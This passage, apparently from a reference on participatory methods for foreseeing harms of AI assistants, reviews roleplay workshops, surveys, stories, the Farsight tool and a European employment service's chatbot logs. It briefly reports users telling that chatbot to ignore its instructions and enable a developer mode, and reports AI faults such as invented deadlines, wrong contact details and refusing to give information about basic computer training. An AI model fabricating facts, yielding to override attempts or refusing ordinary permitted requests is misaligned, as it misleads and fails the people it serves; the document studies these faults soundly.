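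The imagined assistants also rarely contradicted or refused the user. Only 8% of participants had the assistant contradict the user, and whenever the two argued, the user gave in. Three participants had the assistant refuse a request, in a total of four dialogues. The coding produced no category for assistant mistakes. The closest may be the dialogues by three participants in which the user complained that the assistant wasn't funny.

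A third of the dialogues began without the user calling the assistant by name, which implies that it was always listening. Völkel and colleagues suggest that participants may not have considered this, or may have assumed that a perfect assistant would be trustworthy. One participant's assistant asked for the music to be turned down because it could hear the neighbours "getting a bit upset with you". The request is tactful in the dialogue, but it also means that a device next door can hear the neighbours talking.

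### Why imagined assistants behave so well

The instructions partly explain this, since people who are asked for a perfect assistant have little reason to include mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show that they would overlook mistakes if asked about them.

When one person writes both parts, the assistant knows what the user means because the writer does. It doesn't need to ask which cinema the user means unless the writer chooses to include the question. The facts are correct because the writer invented them. The conversation also tends to stop once the problem is solved. One participant asked the assistant to write to her daughter's college about promised help for dyslexia that had not arrived, and left the wording to it. Such a dialogue can end happily when the email is sent, before anyone at the college has read it.

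Conversation roleplaying corrects some of this because the person playing the user doesn't control the replies. Völkel's participants wrote comforting lines for their assistants but didn't have to listen to them, whereas the tenant had to listen to "That sounds very stressful", and it annoyed her. A team that collects written dialogues could get some of the same benefit with little effort by asking two strangers to read them aloud, with a third playing the neighbour.

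However, a person playing the assistant still has a person's competence. Players who forget a fact usually realise it and ask, and because they share the group's understanding of the exercise, they rarely do anything completely irrelevant.

The system Sarkar and colleagues tested in 2023 was much less consistently competent. They asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web, questions about data analysis. It could draw up a table but didn't always do so, and it sometimes ignored online data it could have used. It often listed several possible analyses without helping the user choose between them, and it erased the conversation after 15 turns. Someone playing a helpful data analyst would be unlikely to do any of this.

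Those faults belong to a product that is three years old. Newer models have other faults, many of which turn up only in records of everyday use. People playing an assistant still make different mistakes from a real one. They lose their place, take too long or giggle, whereas a model can give a wrong rule about housing benefit as fluently as the right one, and then give the right one to the next person who asks.

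### Using acted talk as evidence of wants and fears

One reply to the objection is to claim only that a roleplay can show what people want from an assistant and what they fear, and to leave predictions of behaviour to other methods. The tenant's dismay at hearing Dana's address still has value even if real claimants would have phrased their messages differently.

Some faults don't depend on realistic acting. The builders' script would give away Dana's address however badly the tenant played her. But if a developer watches the scene and predicts that claimants will give up when the assistant asks them for a code, the tenant's patience or impatience in a meeting room is poor evidence, because the prediction depends on how people behave when their own rent is due. Groups could note which kind of problem each one is, so that the developers know which still need a trial with real users.

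Claiming less doesn't fully answer the objection, because what people want can also change when something is at stake. Völkel and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer different things in practice than in theory, and that their idea of a perfect assistant may change once they have used one. A tenant who insists on privacy in a workshop may give the assistant all her information on the day the landlord's letter arrives. That doesn't mean she was wrong in the workshop, since she may later be glad that the assistant made her wait for a code. The designers should take her concern seriously, but they shouldn't assume it shows how much time she would give up for privacy.

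### Putting a real model in the conversation

The other reply is to have a real model give the answers. Sarkar and colleagues propose a method called participatory prompting, in which a researcher mediates between the participant and the model. "Prompting" here means writing input for the model, not using discussion prompts.

The preparation takes longer than the session. Sarkar and colleagues compared four systems and chose Bing Chat because it could bring in information from the web. They then spent several weeks finding out which wording worked. Adding "justify your answer", for example, made its suggestions easier to act on. Each participant brings a real problem, ideally a fairly complex decision they had to make recently. The session then proceeds in turns of five steps:

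1. The participant asks for something in their own words.
2. The researcher rewrites the request, using the wording prepared earlier, and sends it to the model.
3. The participant reads the reply.
4. The researcher asks what the participant makes of it: whether it is useful, whether anything is confusing or surprising, and whether anything in it is false or misleading.
5. The researcher helps the participant decide what to ask next, for instance by asking what information is missing.

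Afterwards, the researcher interviews the participant about how such a tool would fit into their work, and may show sketches of other designs. Sarkar and colleagues expect people to judge these sketches more accurately when they have just seen what a real system can do. This is plausible, but they describe the work as still in progress. Their pilot had two participants, both familiar with spreadsheets, and did not compare them with people who had only seen the sketches.

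The method partly answers both halves of the objection, because the replies come from software and participants bring their own problems, so they know the details. However, the second step brings back some of the artificiality, since a participant who would have typed "wages wrong" gets an answer to a much better question. The session shows what the model can do for someone with an expert's help, which may be far more than it does for someone using it alone. Sarkar and colleagues also admit that they found their wording by trial and error, and that another team might have chosen different wording and got different results.

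They had the researcher rewrite requests because people without experience often can't write model input that works well. A team with a particular product in mind can instead put its behaviour rules into the model input once and let participants type for themselves. The council could give a model the rules from its workshop and some sample records, and ask the tenant to make a claim as Dana. An organiser would pause the conversation after each reply to ask the questions in the fourth step.

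The adviser would need to be there too. Sarkar and colleagues' participants were working on decisions they knew well, so they had some chance of spotting a false statement. If the tenant reads in a model's reply that she has 14 days to send proof of her rent, she may call the reply clear and useful, and only the adviser will know that the council has no such deadline. The tenant's belief is also worth recording, since other claimants would probably believe the same thing. To protect her privacy, she should use Dana's details instead of her own, although this makes the conversation somewhat less realistic than one about her own problem.

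Having people play the assistant is still useful, even though a team can now set up a model in an afternoon. IDEO had people play the AI at its summer camp to avoid the distractions of working tools. A model also tends to draw attention to what it can already do, whereas a player can try a manner no one has built and drop it a minute later. And a player can report that a line felt wrong to say. It makes sense to act the scene first, while the design is easy to change, and then run the same scene with a model to see which of the group's decisions still work.

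The table sets out what each kind of session can reveal, with the council's assistant as the example.

| Who replies | What a session can reveal | What it will probably miss | At the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human player everyone can see | Lines that people find rude, intrusive or useless; what they would like in their place; faults that are in the script whatever the user says | How people talk to software; mistakes that only a model makes | The assistant gives Dana's address to anyone who knows her name and date of birth |
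| A hidden wizard who follows rules | How people word requests to what they take for a machine; which style of help works better | Bad timing and misunderstandings, because a person supplies the judgement | Claimants either correct an out-of-date wage or let it pass |
| A real model | False statements, forgotten facts, refusals, delays and replies that vary between runs | Faults that appear only after a change of model; reactions to designs that the model can't yet carry out | The model invents a deadline and the tenant believes it |

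## Who speaks freely in a group exercise

A realistic scene is of little use if the person who notices a fault doesn't mention it. The tenant at the council may need the benefits manager's goodwill when she next makes a claim, and the developers may want him to renew their contract. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what coworkers hold back. They had four existing teams play a card game about AI, then asked each player separately how it compared with discussing ethics at work. Nobody in the game spoke as an assistant or a user, so its lessons apply to conversation roleplaying only by analogy.

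### A card game about what could go wrong

The researchers recruited 16 people. Five worked for a US-based multinational on AI hardware that observes and helps factory workers, and three of their colleagues advised the company on the ethics of its products. Four developed and evaluated algorithmic features at a European streaming company. The other four were activists who raise awareness of policing and prison technology in their city. The researchers included the activists as a contrast because strict hierarchies and tech-company habits influenced them less.

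The game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, is modelled on party games such as Apples to Apples. One of its two designers, Nikolas Martelaro, is also an author of the study. Each round starts with a random "Prompt" card naming an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players then choose cards that name a type of user, an event or an odd circumstance, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts". One player, the Card Czar, doesn't choose a card but leads the discussion of the question in the game's title and picks the winning combination. Each team played for an hour and a half and completed three to eight rounds.

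Fifteen of the 16 players then gave interviews, averaging 34 minutes. Widder and colleagues could not compare the game directly with ordinary meetings, because companies are reluctant to let outsiders hear sensitive discussions. Their account of what people can say at work therefore depends on what the players remembered and were willing to tell them.

### What people said in play and at work

The "random crashes" card led one man to tell his team that a robot he had once worked on had killed its operator. He had never told them this, although they also worked on physical machines and often discussed safety with him. Another player described how delivery apps had put the juice seller on her street corner in India out of business. A woman at the streaming company brought up the surveillance software on everyone's work laptops and the exploitation of workers. She said she would not feel comfortable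 raising these topics with managers in the room.

Discussions at work sounded much narrower. One woman had been told she was too negative, and now voiced disagreement only on the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another described large company meetings where it is hard to object to a new technology because praise and thumbs-up emojis fill the chat during the presentation. When somebody on her team mentioned the climate impact of large language models, nothing came of it because the team had been told to use the models.

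Widder and colleagues call the freedom to raise such concerns a "license to critique". They take the term from research on environmental sustainability standards by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who argued that a standard makes some criticisms legitimate and implicitly rules out others. An organisation therefore has to create the license deliberately if it wants to hear about problems that its standard doesn't list.

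Rank and expertise both affected how freely people felt they could speak. One player felt more comfortable in the game because nothing she said would affect her next paycheck. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was hers. Players without a boss could still feel inhibited. One activist said she might have been sillier in the game if her fellow players had been less critical people.

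The three ethics advisers were a manager and her two subordinates, who said they did not censor themselves. The researchers suggest that a team's norms can make up for its hierarchy. That may be true, but the paper labels quotations by team, so the manager could trace any complaint from her team to one of two people.

The players also described concerns as in or out of "scope", meaning what a team believes it can or will act on. Time pressure, a preference for technical fixes, and the belief that ethics was a specialist's job all narrowed the scope. Widder and colleagues see "out of scope" as a soft way to dismiss a criticism, because nobody has to argue that it is wrong. Suppose the council's adviser says that some claimants will lose touch with the only clerk who notices when they are in trouble. The benefits manager can answer pleasantly that staffing is a matter for another meeting, which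 gives the adviser nothing to argue against.

### Criticising an imaginary product and a real one

People could speak freely in the game partly because it wasn't about anyone's own product. One of the ethics advisers had seen the same thing in training sessions, where people discussed hypothetical cases openly but became defensive when discussing their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly and more likely to help people find allies, as one did for a player who learned which of her colleagues shared her concerns. This conclusion rests on what players said soon after the game, since the researchers did not follow the teams to see whether products changed or alliances lasted.

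People are less free to criticise in a VSCA workshop than in a game about locusts and delivery robots, because they act out lines that developers in the room have just written. When the tenant says that a line made her feel like a suspect, the developer who wrote it is sitting opposite her, but he can also rewrite it that afternoon. Organisers could let a group practise on another organisation's assistant before its own, much as the older adults in San Francisco began with an imaginary toilet.

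### How discussion prompts limit a discussion

Questions prompt people to discuss a subject, but also limit what they discuss. At the streaming company, one employee said the internal ethics tools used directed questions, such as whether a system uses protected demographic information. A team that has to answer that question will discuss it, but she found that the tools covered broader effects on society less.

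Written questions can still protect people with little power. Widder and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues in which some workers feared that raising fairness problems would get them labelled troublemakers. A checklist could support them by making the subject legitimate to raise. If a junior developer raises a problem unprompted in a roleplay, it looks like a complaint, but a written question lets her raise it as part of the exercise.

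The council's four discussion prompts show the limiting effect, because all of them, including the one about harm, are worded as if there will be an assistant. A tenant who would prefer the council to hire another clerk has no obvious place to say so. *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) describes a workshop that introduced "Question Zero", the question of whether it is necessary to deploy an AI system in this context at all. The council could put this question first, but if it has already signed the contract, the tenants will soon realise that their answer makes no difference. The organiser should tell them beforehand who could still act on a "no".

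Ending with "Is there anything else?" relies on the least powerful person in the group to raise the most awkward subject. Widder and colleagues doubt that written disclaimers do enough, and recommend building features such as randomness into the exercise. After a roleplay, players could draw cards such as "the clerk who used to answer the phone" or "a claimant's landlord" and say what the scene would mean for that person. A junior developer who draws the clerk can talk about job losses without having chosen the subject. The deck is still limited to the cards somebody chose to include.

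### Managers and workers in the same workshop

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) brought managers and workers together to discuss "manager clone agents", AI systems that imitate a particular manager and act in the manager's name, for instance by attending a meeting or approving leave. Thirteen managers and ten workers took part in six two-hour workshops of three to five people each. They came from industries as different as car manufacturing, healthcare and television, so most of the workers were probably not in a workshop with their own boss.

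Participants first recalled occasions when a manager's presence or absence had made a difference at work. They then imagined a clone in the manager's place. The researchers asked managers to think as leaders delegating authority to the clone, and workers as people taking direction from it. Each participant spent 15 minutes writing a story about this future. As each person presented their story, the others responded as managers or workers in it, according to their real positions. This is closer to roleplaying a conversation than the card game is, although participants reacted to a story rather than speaking with the clone.

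Managers feared having to answer for what the clone said, while workers feared being blamed if they followed its advice and the work went wrong. Some managers planned to use the time it saved them to build relationships with senior people. For workers, the clone meant fewer casual conversations in which to show a manager what they had achieved. A vice president thought a clone could take over onboarding sessions completely because they were repetitive, but a worker with one to two years' experience said that a new employee was exactly the person who needed a human being.

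A developer who had interviewed only the vice president might have automated onboarding first. But the instructions probably caused some of the disagreement, because one group had to imagine giving direction through a clone and the other had to imagine receiving it. Most managers have managers too, so they could also have imagined receiving it. If the vice president had written about joining a company and being welcomed by a clone of its chief executive, he might have been less willing to give up onboarding.

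To offset the difference in power, the researchers gave everyone dedicated turns, rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas. Dedicated turns give a worker time to speak, but she still has to decide what is safe to say. Some workers were outspoken, including one who said she would support anything that helped to diminish or overturn the power structure between leaders and workers. However, Hu and colleagues report that participants in the mixed workshops found it difficult to imagine alternatives to existing hierarchies, and they suggest sessions for workers only. They held no such sessions, so it is unclear whether the managers' presence caused the difficulty.

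### Playing someone who is not there

Organisers who can't include a group in a workshop sometimes ask other people to play its members. *AI-Supported Participatory Workshops* (Tomitsch, Fredericks et al., 2025) describes three urban-planning workshops that did this, with 23, 9 and 12 participants. In the first, everyone received one human and one non-human character, such as a baker and a koala, and helped imagine a place 40 years in the future. In the other two, participants played residents and officials of Casuarina Waters, an invented suburb that had flooded, and debated whether to rebuild it or move to higher ground.

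Each character had a card with a backstory. In the first workshop, participants mostly spoke as themselves, and the organisers had not asked them to act. In the second, they prepared with a two-minute meditation on details such as what their character had eaten for breakfast. Participants in the second and third workshops enjoyed their parts, invented further details and asked questions that suited their characters. One asked how likely "my studio" was to flood again.

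But the process didn't require anyone to know what losing a studio is like. Tomitsch and colleagues lacked the time and resources for research, so they based the cards on their own experience of community engagement projects, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The nine people in the second workshop consulted communities for a living. When a player like this adds a convincing detail to a card, the group may remember it as something residents said.

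A role can also keep the person playing it from speaking freely. One participant thought the local wetland should be the most important voice in the decision, but felt obliged to tone this down because they were playing a city planner. The group heard a guess about what a planner would say instead of the participant's sincere opinion.

An assigned role can, however, make it safer for someone with little power to speak. In *Judgment Call*, a game for product teams, each player randomly receives a stakeholder, an ethical value and a stance, and writes reviews of a technology from that position. If a junior employee writes a scathing review, her manager can't tell whether she agrees with it. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adapted version of the game, in which 45 undergraduates discussed technologies alongside language models with different ethical outlooks,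 had a positive influence on the students' ethical sensitivity. This result doesn't show whether a review written on behalf of a blind user resembles one a blind user would write.

Imagining a group's view can remind designers that the group exists, but only its members can tell them when they have imagined that view wrongly. The tenant thought of the phone left in Dana's former partner's flat, which a developer playing Dana would probably have missed. One tenant can't speak for every claimant either, but she can reject a premise, and the organisers can ask her again next month.

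Tomitsch and colleagues warn that a workshop about a crisis may bring back trauma, which is a good reason not to ask people to act out their own worst experiences. They recommend roleplay as a "first step" whose results a team takes back into the actual project. The council could likewise have someone else play Dana, then pay a person who has left an abusive partner to review and correct the script in private.

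### Making it safer to disagree

One remedy is to let each group meet separately first. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) kept gig workers apart from policy makers and platform employees so that the workers would not hesitate to speak, and passed proposed solutions and rankings from one group to the next. It did not run mixed workshops for comparison. *Voice to Vision* (2025), a civic planning project, observed that people participated more equally in more homogeneous groups, although the team also valued what came out of conversations between generations. The council could hold a tenants' meeting before the joint one, and the adviser could then present the objections without saying who made them.

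Another option is an independent facilitator. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company workshop on the EU's AI Act in which the organisers divided eight employees into groups balanced by seniority and knowledge. An external co-facilitator kept separate notes on moments of insight and resistance. The workshop didn't test whether people spoke more freely with an outsider present. A facilitator can count interruptions, but will miss the objections that a tenant has learned not to make. *Ohhh, He's the Boss!* (2025), a study of developers, designers and users of open-source software, acknowledges that a workshop can't accurately show how people have internalised the power around them.

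Facilitators also have power. In the first of the two flood workshops, the organisers added a Wizard of Oz facilitator, a talking device called Sage. It reduced the influence of one dominant player, and the "mayor" quoted it to calm an argument. But participants later said they felt coerced when Sage pushed them to decide.

The remedy with the clearest test is software that argues against the majority. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested this with 48 people in groups of three senior members and one junior. Every group completed decision tasks with and without counterarguments from a language model. Participants were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome when they had the counterarguments, with notable gains among minority members. However, a junior member can be satisfied with a discussion even if her own objection never came up. *Investigating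 LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a tool aimed more directly at this problem. It rewords an objection that a member sends privately and presents it to the group anonymously. In a group with only one junior member, the others may still guess who wrote it.

These studies did not test two simpler remedies. The first is a record of dissent, which would list the objections the group did not accept, in the objectors' own words and without names. With this record, the council's notes would not show a consensus when the tenant had merely stopped arguing. The council could also name a person who must answer each objection in writing by a certain date. This would address the complaint of a player in Widder and colleagues' study, who said good team conversations rarely turned into anything her organisation could use.

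Requiring an answer could make people more guarded, though. Another player warned that teams might resist the game if it became part of a compliance process. The council could hold the roleplay and discussion without the benefits manager and let the participants decide at the end which objections to send him. He would have to answer those objections but would not know who had said what or which objections the group had withheld.

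## Stories, surveys and software as other ways to foresee harm

Making it safer to disagree in a workshop takes more time and money. The council could instead have people read a short story about a claim that goes wrong, survey a few hundred tenants online, or give its developers software that suggests possible harms. If any of these revealed the same faults as the workshop, there would be little reason to ask a tenant to play Dana.

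### Helping people name more harms

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories widen the range of harms people think of. They recruited 45 people, mostly from computing, who had some interest or coursework in AI ethics, and randomly divided them into three groups of 15. Everyone attended a short tutorial and completed part of a model card, a document that describes what an AI system is for and how it might help or hurt people. Each participant had to write at least two good and two bad uses of the system.

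The control group went straight from the tutorial to the card. The readers first saw two short stories about a health product, one where it helps someone and one where it does harm. In one story of harm, software that reads facial expressions gives a smiling student a low risk score for depression, so her therapist never asks about suicide. The discussion group spent about 15 minutes on such stories in an online room, where a language model played a moderator and two experts, and participants could join in.

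Two coders sorted the harms on the cards into 17 types, such as privacy violations and stereotyping, from a list by Shelby and colleagues. Their counts add up as follows:

| | Control group | Readers | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share belonging to the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

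Shannon entropy rises as the harms spread more evenly over more types. Dividing the harms equally among about 5, 8 and 13 types would give these values. The stories therefore made people's lists much more varied, though only about a tenth longer. According to the abstract, people who read stories covered all 17 types, but only those who also had a discussion did.

The difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Seven types appeared only in the discussion group, and three of them rest on a single harm each, so a few different coding decisions would have changed the total. The significance tests don't resolve this uncertainty, because they give t values in the hundreds. The answers of 45 people could hardly produce values that large, and they probably reflect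 how many times a computer resampled the answers.

A more varied list isn't necessarily a better forecast either. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured breadth, not whether the harms were correct or severe. Some of the remarks they quote from people in the story conditions are about biased hiring software and deepfakes, which aren't health products. But someone in the control group pointed out that judging people by their facial expressions is unfair to those who don't naturally smile, a problem a developer could test for. The discussion group also had more time, and the simulated experts may have supplied some of the harms that participants wrote down.

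The stories began as a kind of roleplay. A language model wrote the words, thoughts and actions of a therapist and a student, turn by turn, and then condensed them into about five sentences. Producing a scene this way takes little effort. However, the model's instructions specified how the product would fail, so the scene could illustrate that harm but was unlikely to reveal a different one. Players in a workshop, by contrast, don't know in advance what will go wrong.

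Software can also remind developers to consider harm while they work. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that runs beside the window where a developer writes prompts. It finds news reports of AI incidents that resemble the planned application, and a language model suggests how people might use the application, who might be affected and how it might harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions and add others. Developers seem to need such a reminder. In a preliminary study with ten people at Google, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts.

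The main study had 42 participants, also recruited at Google. They first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the possible harms of an email summariser. Each then used either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a document of existing guidance to think about a tool for detecting toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the document named 0.14 fewer. Both gains are very large by the usual standards (Cohen's d of 1.21 and 1.27).

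This design is better than asking developers whether they liked the software, because it tests what they could do once they no longer had it. But both lists came from the same session, so the gain may have faded by the following week. Seven raters, four of whom wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was. The average ratings did not change, but the raters agreed so little (kappas of 0.14 and 0.09) that they might have missed a real change. A summariser also doesn't hold a conversation, so the gain may not carry over to foreseeing faults in conversations.

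Later tools have automated more of the work. Zhao and colleagues cite RiskRAG, a 2025 system that uses model cards and reports of real incidents to draft summaries of risks. They worry that people who use such tools will rely on the AI's judgement instead of their own, and they designed their stories to let readers list the harms themselves. Farsight's results are somewhat reassuring, since its users named more harms on their own after using it. But a developer at the council could take a long list of suggestions as a reason not to consult a tenant.

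### Reaching people outside the workshop

A survey can reach far more people than a workshop, including those who would never give up an afternoon to attend one. Mun, Jiang and colleagues, in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruiting similar numbers from five ethnic categories and from older and younger adults. The questions led them from AI in general to a decision about one use of it:

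1. Respondents read about "Tech-X", which resembles current AI, and "Tech-X 10", a more capable version five to ten years away. They said whether each should exist and listed tasks it could do.
2. They chose the task that they thought the technology would change most.
3. They described the benefits of using AI for this task, the harms if someone misused it, and the harms if it worked badly. Each time, they named the people most affected and rated the size of the effect.
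4. They imagined that nobody ever used AI for this task, and described the harms and benefits of that.
5. They decided whether anyone should develop this use, and said how confident they were and whether others would agree.

When respondents thought about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological effects, such as manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health. When they thought about AI that worked badly, the most common concerns were financial and economic harm (34%) and physical harm (30%). Mun and colleagues compared the answers with an experts' list of harms and found some that the list lacked or covered in less detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. For example, one respondent expected people to lose trust in medical professionals if the AI failed. The experts had discussed environmental harm and the labour behind AI data, which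 respondents seldom mentioned.

The questions about not using AI were particularly informative. The best predictor of whether respondents wanted their chosen use developed was how much harm they expected if nobody developed it. Their ratings of the harms of developing it had no clear relation to this yes-or-no answer. General attitudes may explain part of the result, since more than half of those who opposed their chosen use also thought that Tech-X should not exist. Still, 43% saw some benefit to human growth in doing without AI, such as learning a skill or relying more on one another. The council's discussion prompts could follow "Question Zero", on whether to use AI at all, with two questions from this survey about what claimants would lose and what they would keep if the council never built the assistant.

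The survey was also cheap. Respondents took a median of 25 minutes and earned $9.67 an hour, or about $4 each. That comes to roughly $1,200 in total, not counting the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time. To reduce the analysis work, three of the researchers developed categories from 80 people's answers and had GPT-4 sort the rest. However, an online survey in English misses people who don't use the internet or don't read English well, and a benefits office has to serve both.

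The survey format can't show how a conversation goes wrong. One respondent predicted that repeated misunderstandings would frustrate learners and make them reluctant to continue. The prediction is sensible, but it includes no exchange between a learner and an assistant, so a developer can't tell which reply caused the misunderstanding or whether one short question would have cleared it up. Respondents also chose different tasks, so no single product received 295 opinions. The council could avoid the second problem by asking everyone about housing benefit, but tenants would still be describing an assistant they hadn't heard.

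### Stories that stop at a decision

People have to be more specific to finish a story than to answer a survey. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, propose stories about future AI that stop when a character has to make a choice. Readers complete the story, and their choice indirectly reveals their values, which is also what a roleplay is meant to do.

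In one of these stories, "The Nanny Bot", two parents returning to full-time work need someone to look after their baby for an hour or two at the end of the day. On a website that sells robots, they copy the settings their friends chose and start changing them to suit their own family. The story stops as they consider the robot's personality, skin colour and gender, and resumes when they have finished. Some readers cared about punctuality and safety, while others wanted the robot to preserve the family's language and habits. Readers differed widely on how much independence and privacy the robot should have.

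Liao and Muller tried the method with six volunteers and in one short group workshop, so their results are examples of what it can bring out rather than evidence that it works better than an interview. They found that interviews brought out people's reasons, while people who wrote were more willing to explore what happened afterwards. Writing has an advantage over acting here, since a writer needs only a paragraph to reach the day Dana's wrong payment arrives.

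As with the imagined dialogues with perfect voice assistants, though, the writer controls both sides. Organisers also have to know where the difficult decision is before they can stop the story there. The council could write a story that stops when a stranger types Dana's name and date of birth. Tenants would have a lot to say about it, but the council would already have noticed the danger. The builders' script had no decision at that point, because the assistant read out the address.

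Liao and Muller suggest starting with more open stories, perhaps only an opening and the main characters, and narrowing them later. Readers can also reject the choice a story offers. When asked whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robots or migrant workers, some participants proposed employing people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the rest.

### What acting adds for its cost

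The methods differ most in how closely they examine the conversation and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | Main cost | People reached | Detail about the conversation | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation roleplaying | Preparation and hours of a group's time | Usually a small group per session | High: wording, order and people's reactions to each line | Mostly participants' and organisers' reports; no separate test of the acting |
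| Reading or discussing stories | Writing and checking the stories, then under an hour per person | 30 in the experiment | A finished scene whose outcome the author chose | More types of harm than a control group, but nobody checked their accuracy |
| Survey | About $4 per person, plus analysis | 295 | Almost none | Harms that experts had missed, but no comparison with another method |
| Unfinished story | A page of text and time to write or talk | Six volunteers and one workshop | Only what the writer invents | Promising examples |
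| Farsight | Building the software, then a few minutes of a developer's time | 42 in the study; potentially any developer who writes model input | Little, because it works from a description of the application | Two or three more harms named without help; unreliable ratings of their importance |

Some of the faults in the council's design could probably have been found without roleplay. An assistant that looks up records from a name and a date of birth is an obvious privacy risk, and software like Farsight might well suggest it before any tenant arrived. It would be less likely to suggest that Dana's old phone is still in her former partner's flat. A tenant could mention this in an interview, but only if someone thought to ask about the code. Roleplay seems most useful for faults that depend on the order of the conversation or on how a line sounds, such as the sympathetic remark that irritated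 the tenant.

A team can therefore do less acting if it uses the easier methods first. The council could collect possible harms from software and a survey, pick the few that depend on what the assistant says, and ask the tenant and the adviser to act out only those.

None of these four studies compared people who act out a scenario with people who simply discuss it, and neither did Sadek and colleagues' evaluation plan, IDEO's camp or the San Francisco workshop. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether even this much acting is worthwhile, because a roleplay almost always comes with a discussion. In the healthcare experiment, where nobody acted, people who discussed the stories named more types of harm than people who only read them. Some of what organisers credit to acting may likewise come from the conversation afterwards, which the council could have without asking anyone to perform.

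Zhao and colleagues' experiment could test this by adding a group that acts out the therapist's session with the student and then discusses it, in the same total time as the discussion group. But counting only types of harm would undervalue what the actors might find. The coders would class the disclosure of Dana's address as a privacy violation and her irritation as diminished well-being, and the control group named both types without reading a story. The researchers would also need to count the faults that people could trace to a particular line, since those are the ones a developer can fix.

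## Problems found in diaries, conversation logs and released models

Zhao and colleagues counted the harms people named, but had no product in use to check the lists against. Records of real use allow a partial check. Logs contain everything users typed, but not what they thought of the replies. Users give those opinions in diaries, though only about the faults they noticed. Companies sometimes explain why they withdrew a release, but they choose what to disclose.

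### An employment service's logs

In early 2024, a large public employment service in Europe put a careers assistant on its website. It was a version of ChatGPT that also looked up information in databases of professions, education and training. Users soon complained publicly about false information and gender-biased job suggestions. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) studied the logs from February and March of that year, which held 16,908 sessions in over 50 languages.

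Much of this material had little to do with careers. People asked how to make lasagna, or told the assistant to ignore its instructions and enable a developer mode. Such messages seemed to outnumber the genuine questions. A workshop player with a jobseeker's card has no reason to send them, so a roleplay would mislead developers about what the assistant has to handle.

To find genuine conversations, the researchers kept sessions in the main language that had more than one user message, no restart and none of the website's ready-made questions. From the remaining 1,863 sessions, they chose 187 in which the user disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, a disability, migrant status or financial distress. Those 187 sessions contained 593 replies from the assistant.

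Five researchers drafted a list of values and ways to violate them from a random sample of conversations. Three coders and the lead researcher then checked each of the 593 replies against nine values and described how any fault affected the user. They made 1,034 notes, which a joint review cut to 585. One reply could receive several notes, and a fault could count again in later replies, so 585 notes don't mean that 585 replies were faulty.

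The nine values were truthfulness, helpfulness, constructiveness, courtesy, prudence, sensitivity, attentivity, coherence and clarity. The researchers found 32 types of misalignment with these values. Attentivity, which means keeping track of what matters in the conversation, had the most problems, affecting about 26% of cases, while clarity had the fewest, at 6%. In one example, the assistant suggested teaching to a user who had said they no longer wanted to teach. The assistant lost track even though the sessions averaged only about three replies each.

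The logs also made the public complaint about gender bias more specific. Motnikar and colleagues traced it to several values, including prudence, because the assistant assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, and courtesy, because the assistant has to address people correctly. This detail is more useful to a developer than a general charge of bias. Different problems also need different remedies, since clearer instructions may fix the tone, while a wrong phone number may come from a database.

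However, the filters probably removed some of the worst conversations. The sample leaves out jobseekers who left after one useless answer, restarted in frustration or wrote in a minority language. The researchers also judged the effects on users without asking them, and did not measure how closely the coders agreed. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and Motnikar and colleagues expect newer models to avoid some of these faults, so the percentages are weak evidence about assistants in 2026, though the list of fault types is likely to stay useful for longer.

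### Which faults a roleplay could have raised

Motnikar and colleagues did not ask whether anyone could have foreseen these faults. The sorting in this table was done for this reference, with the benefit of hindsight.

| What the assistant did | Could a roleplay raise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Told users "It's never too late!" | Plausibly | A kind scriptwriter could write this, and an older jobseeker could object |
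| Offered patronising sympathy to a user with mental health problems | Plausibly | The tone is easy to hear when someone reads the line aloud |
| Sent a user who had mentioned a health limitation to a disability organisation | Plausibly | A player with a similar limitation could explain why this is tactless |
| Left out how unlikely people are to succeed as YouTubers | Plausibly | A careers adviser in the group would know the risk |
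| Assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman | In part | A group can worry about stereotypes, but only the system's replies show where they appear |
| Suggested a career the user had ruled out | Depends on the system | A person playing the assistant would probably remember |
| Said "hello" in the middle of a conversation | Depends on the system | A person would hardly ever do this |
| Gave networking advice to someone interested in information networks | Depends on the system | A person could usually tell which meaning the user intended |
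| Gave a wrong address and phone number | Depends on the system | The error comes from the model or its data, which the players don't use |
| Refused to give information about basic computer training | Depends on the system | Nobody would write this refusal into a careers script |

The rows marked "plausibly" mostly concern attitude and advice, which people can get wrong in the same way as software. Even these faults would come up only if someone wrote or improvised the line. For instance, the assistant addressed an adolescent as "Dear Sir". If a script had opened that way, a teenager in the group would have noticed immediately, but an improvising player would have looked at the teenager and said something else.

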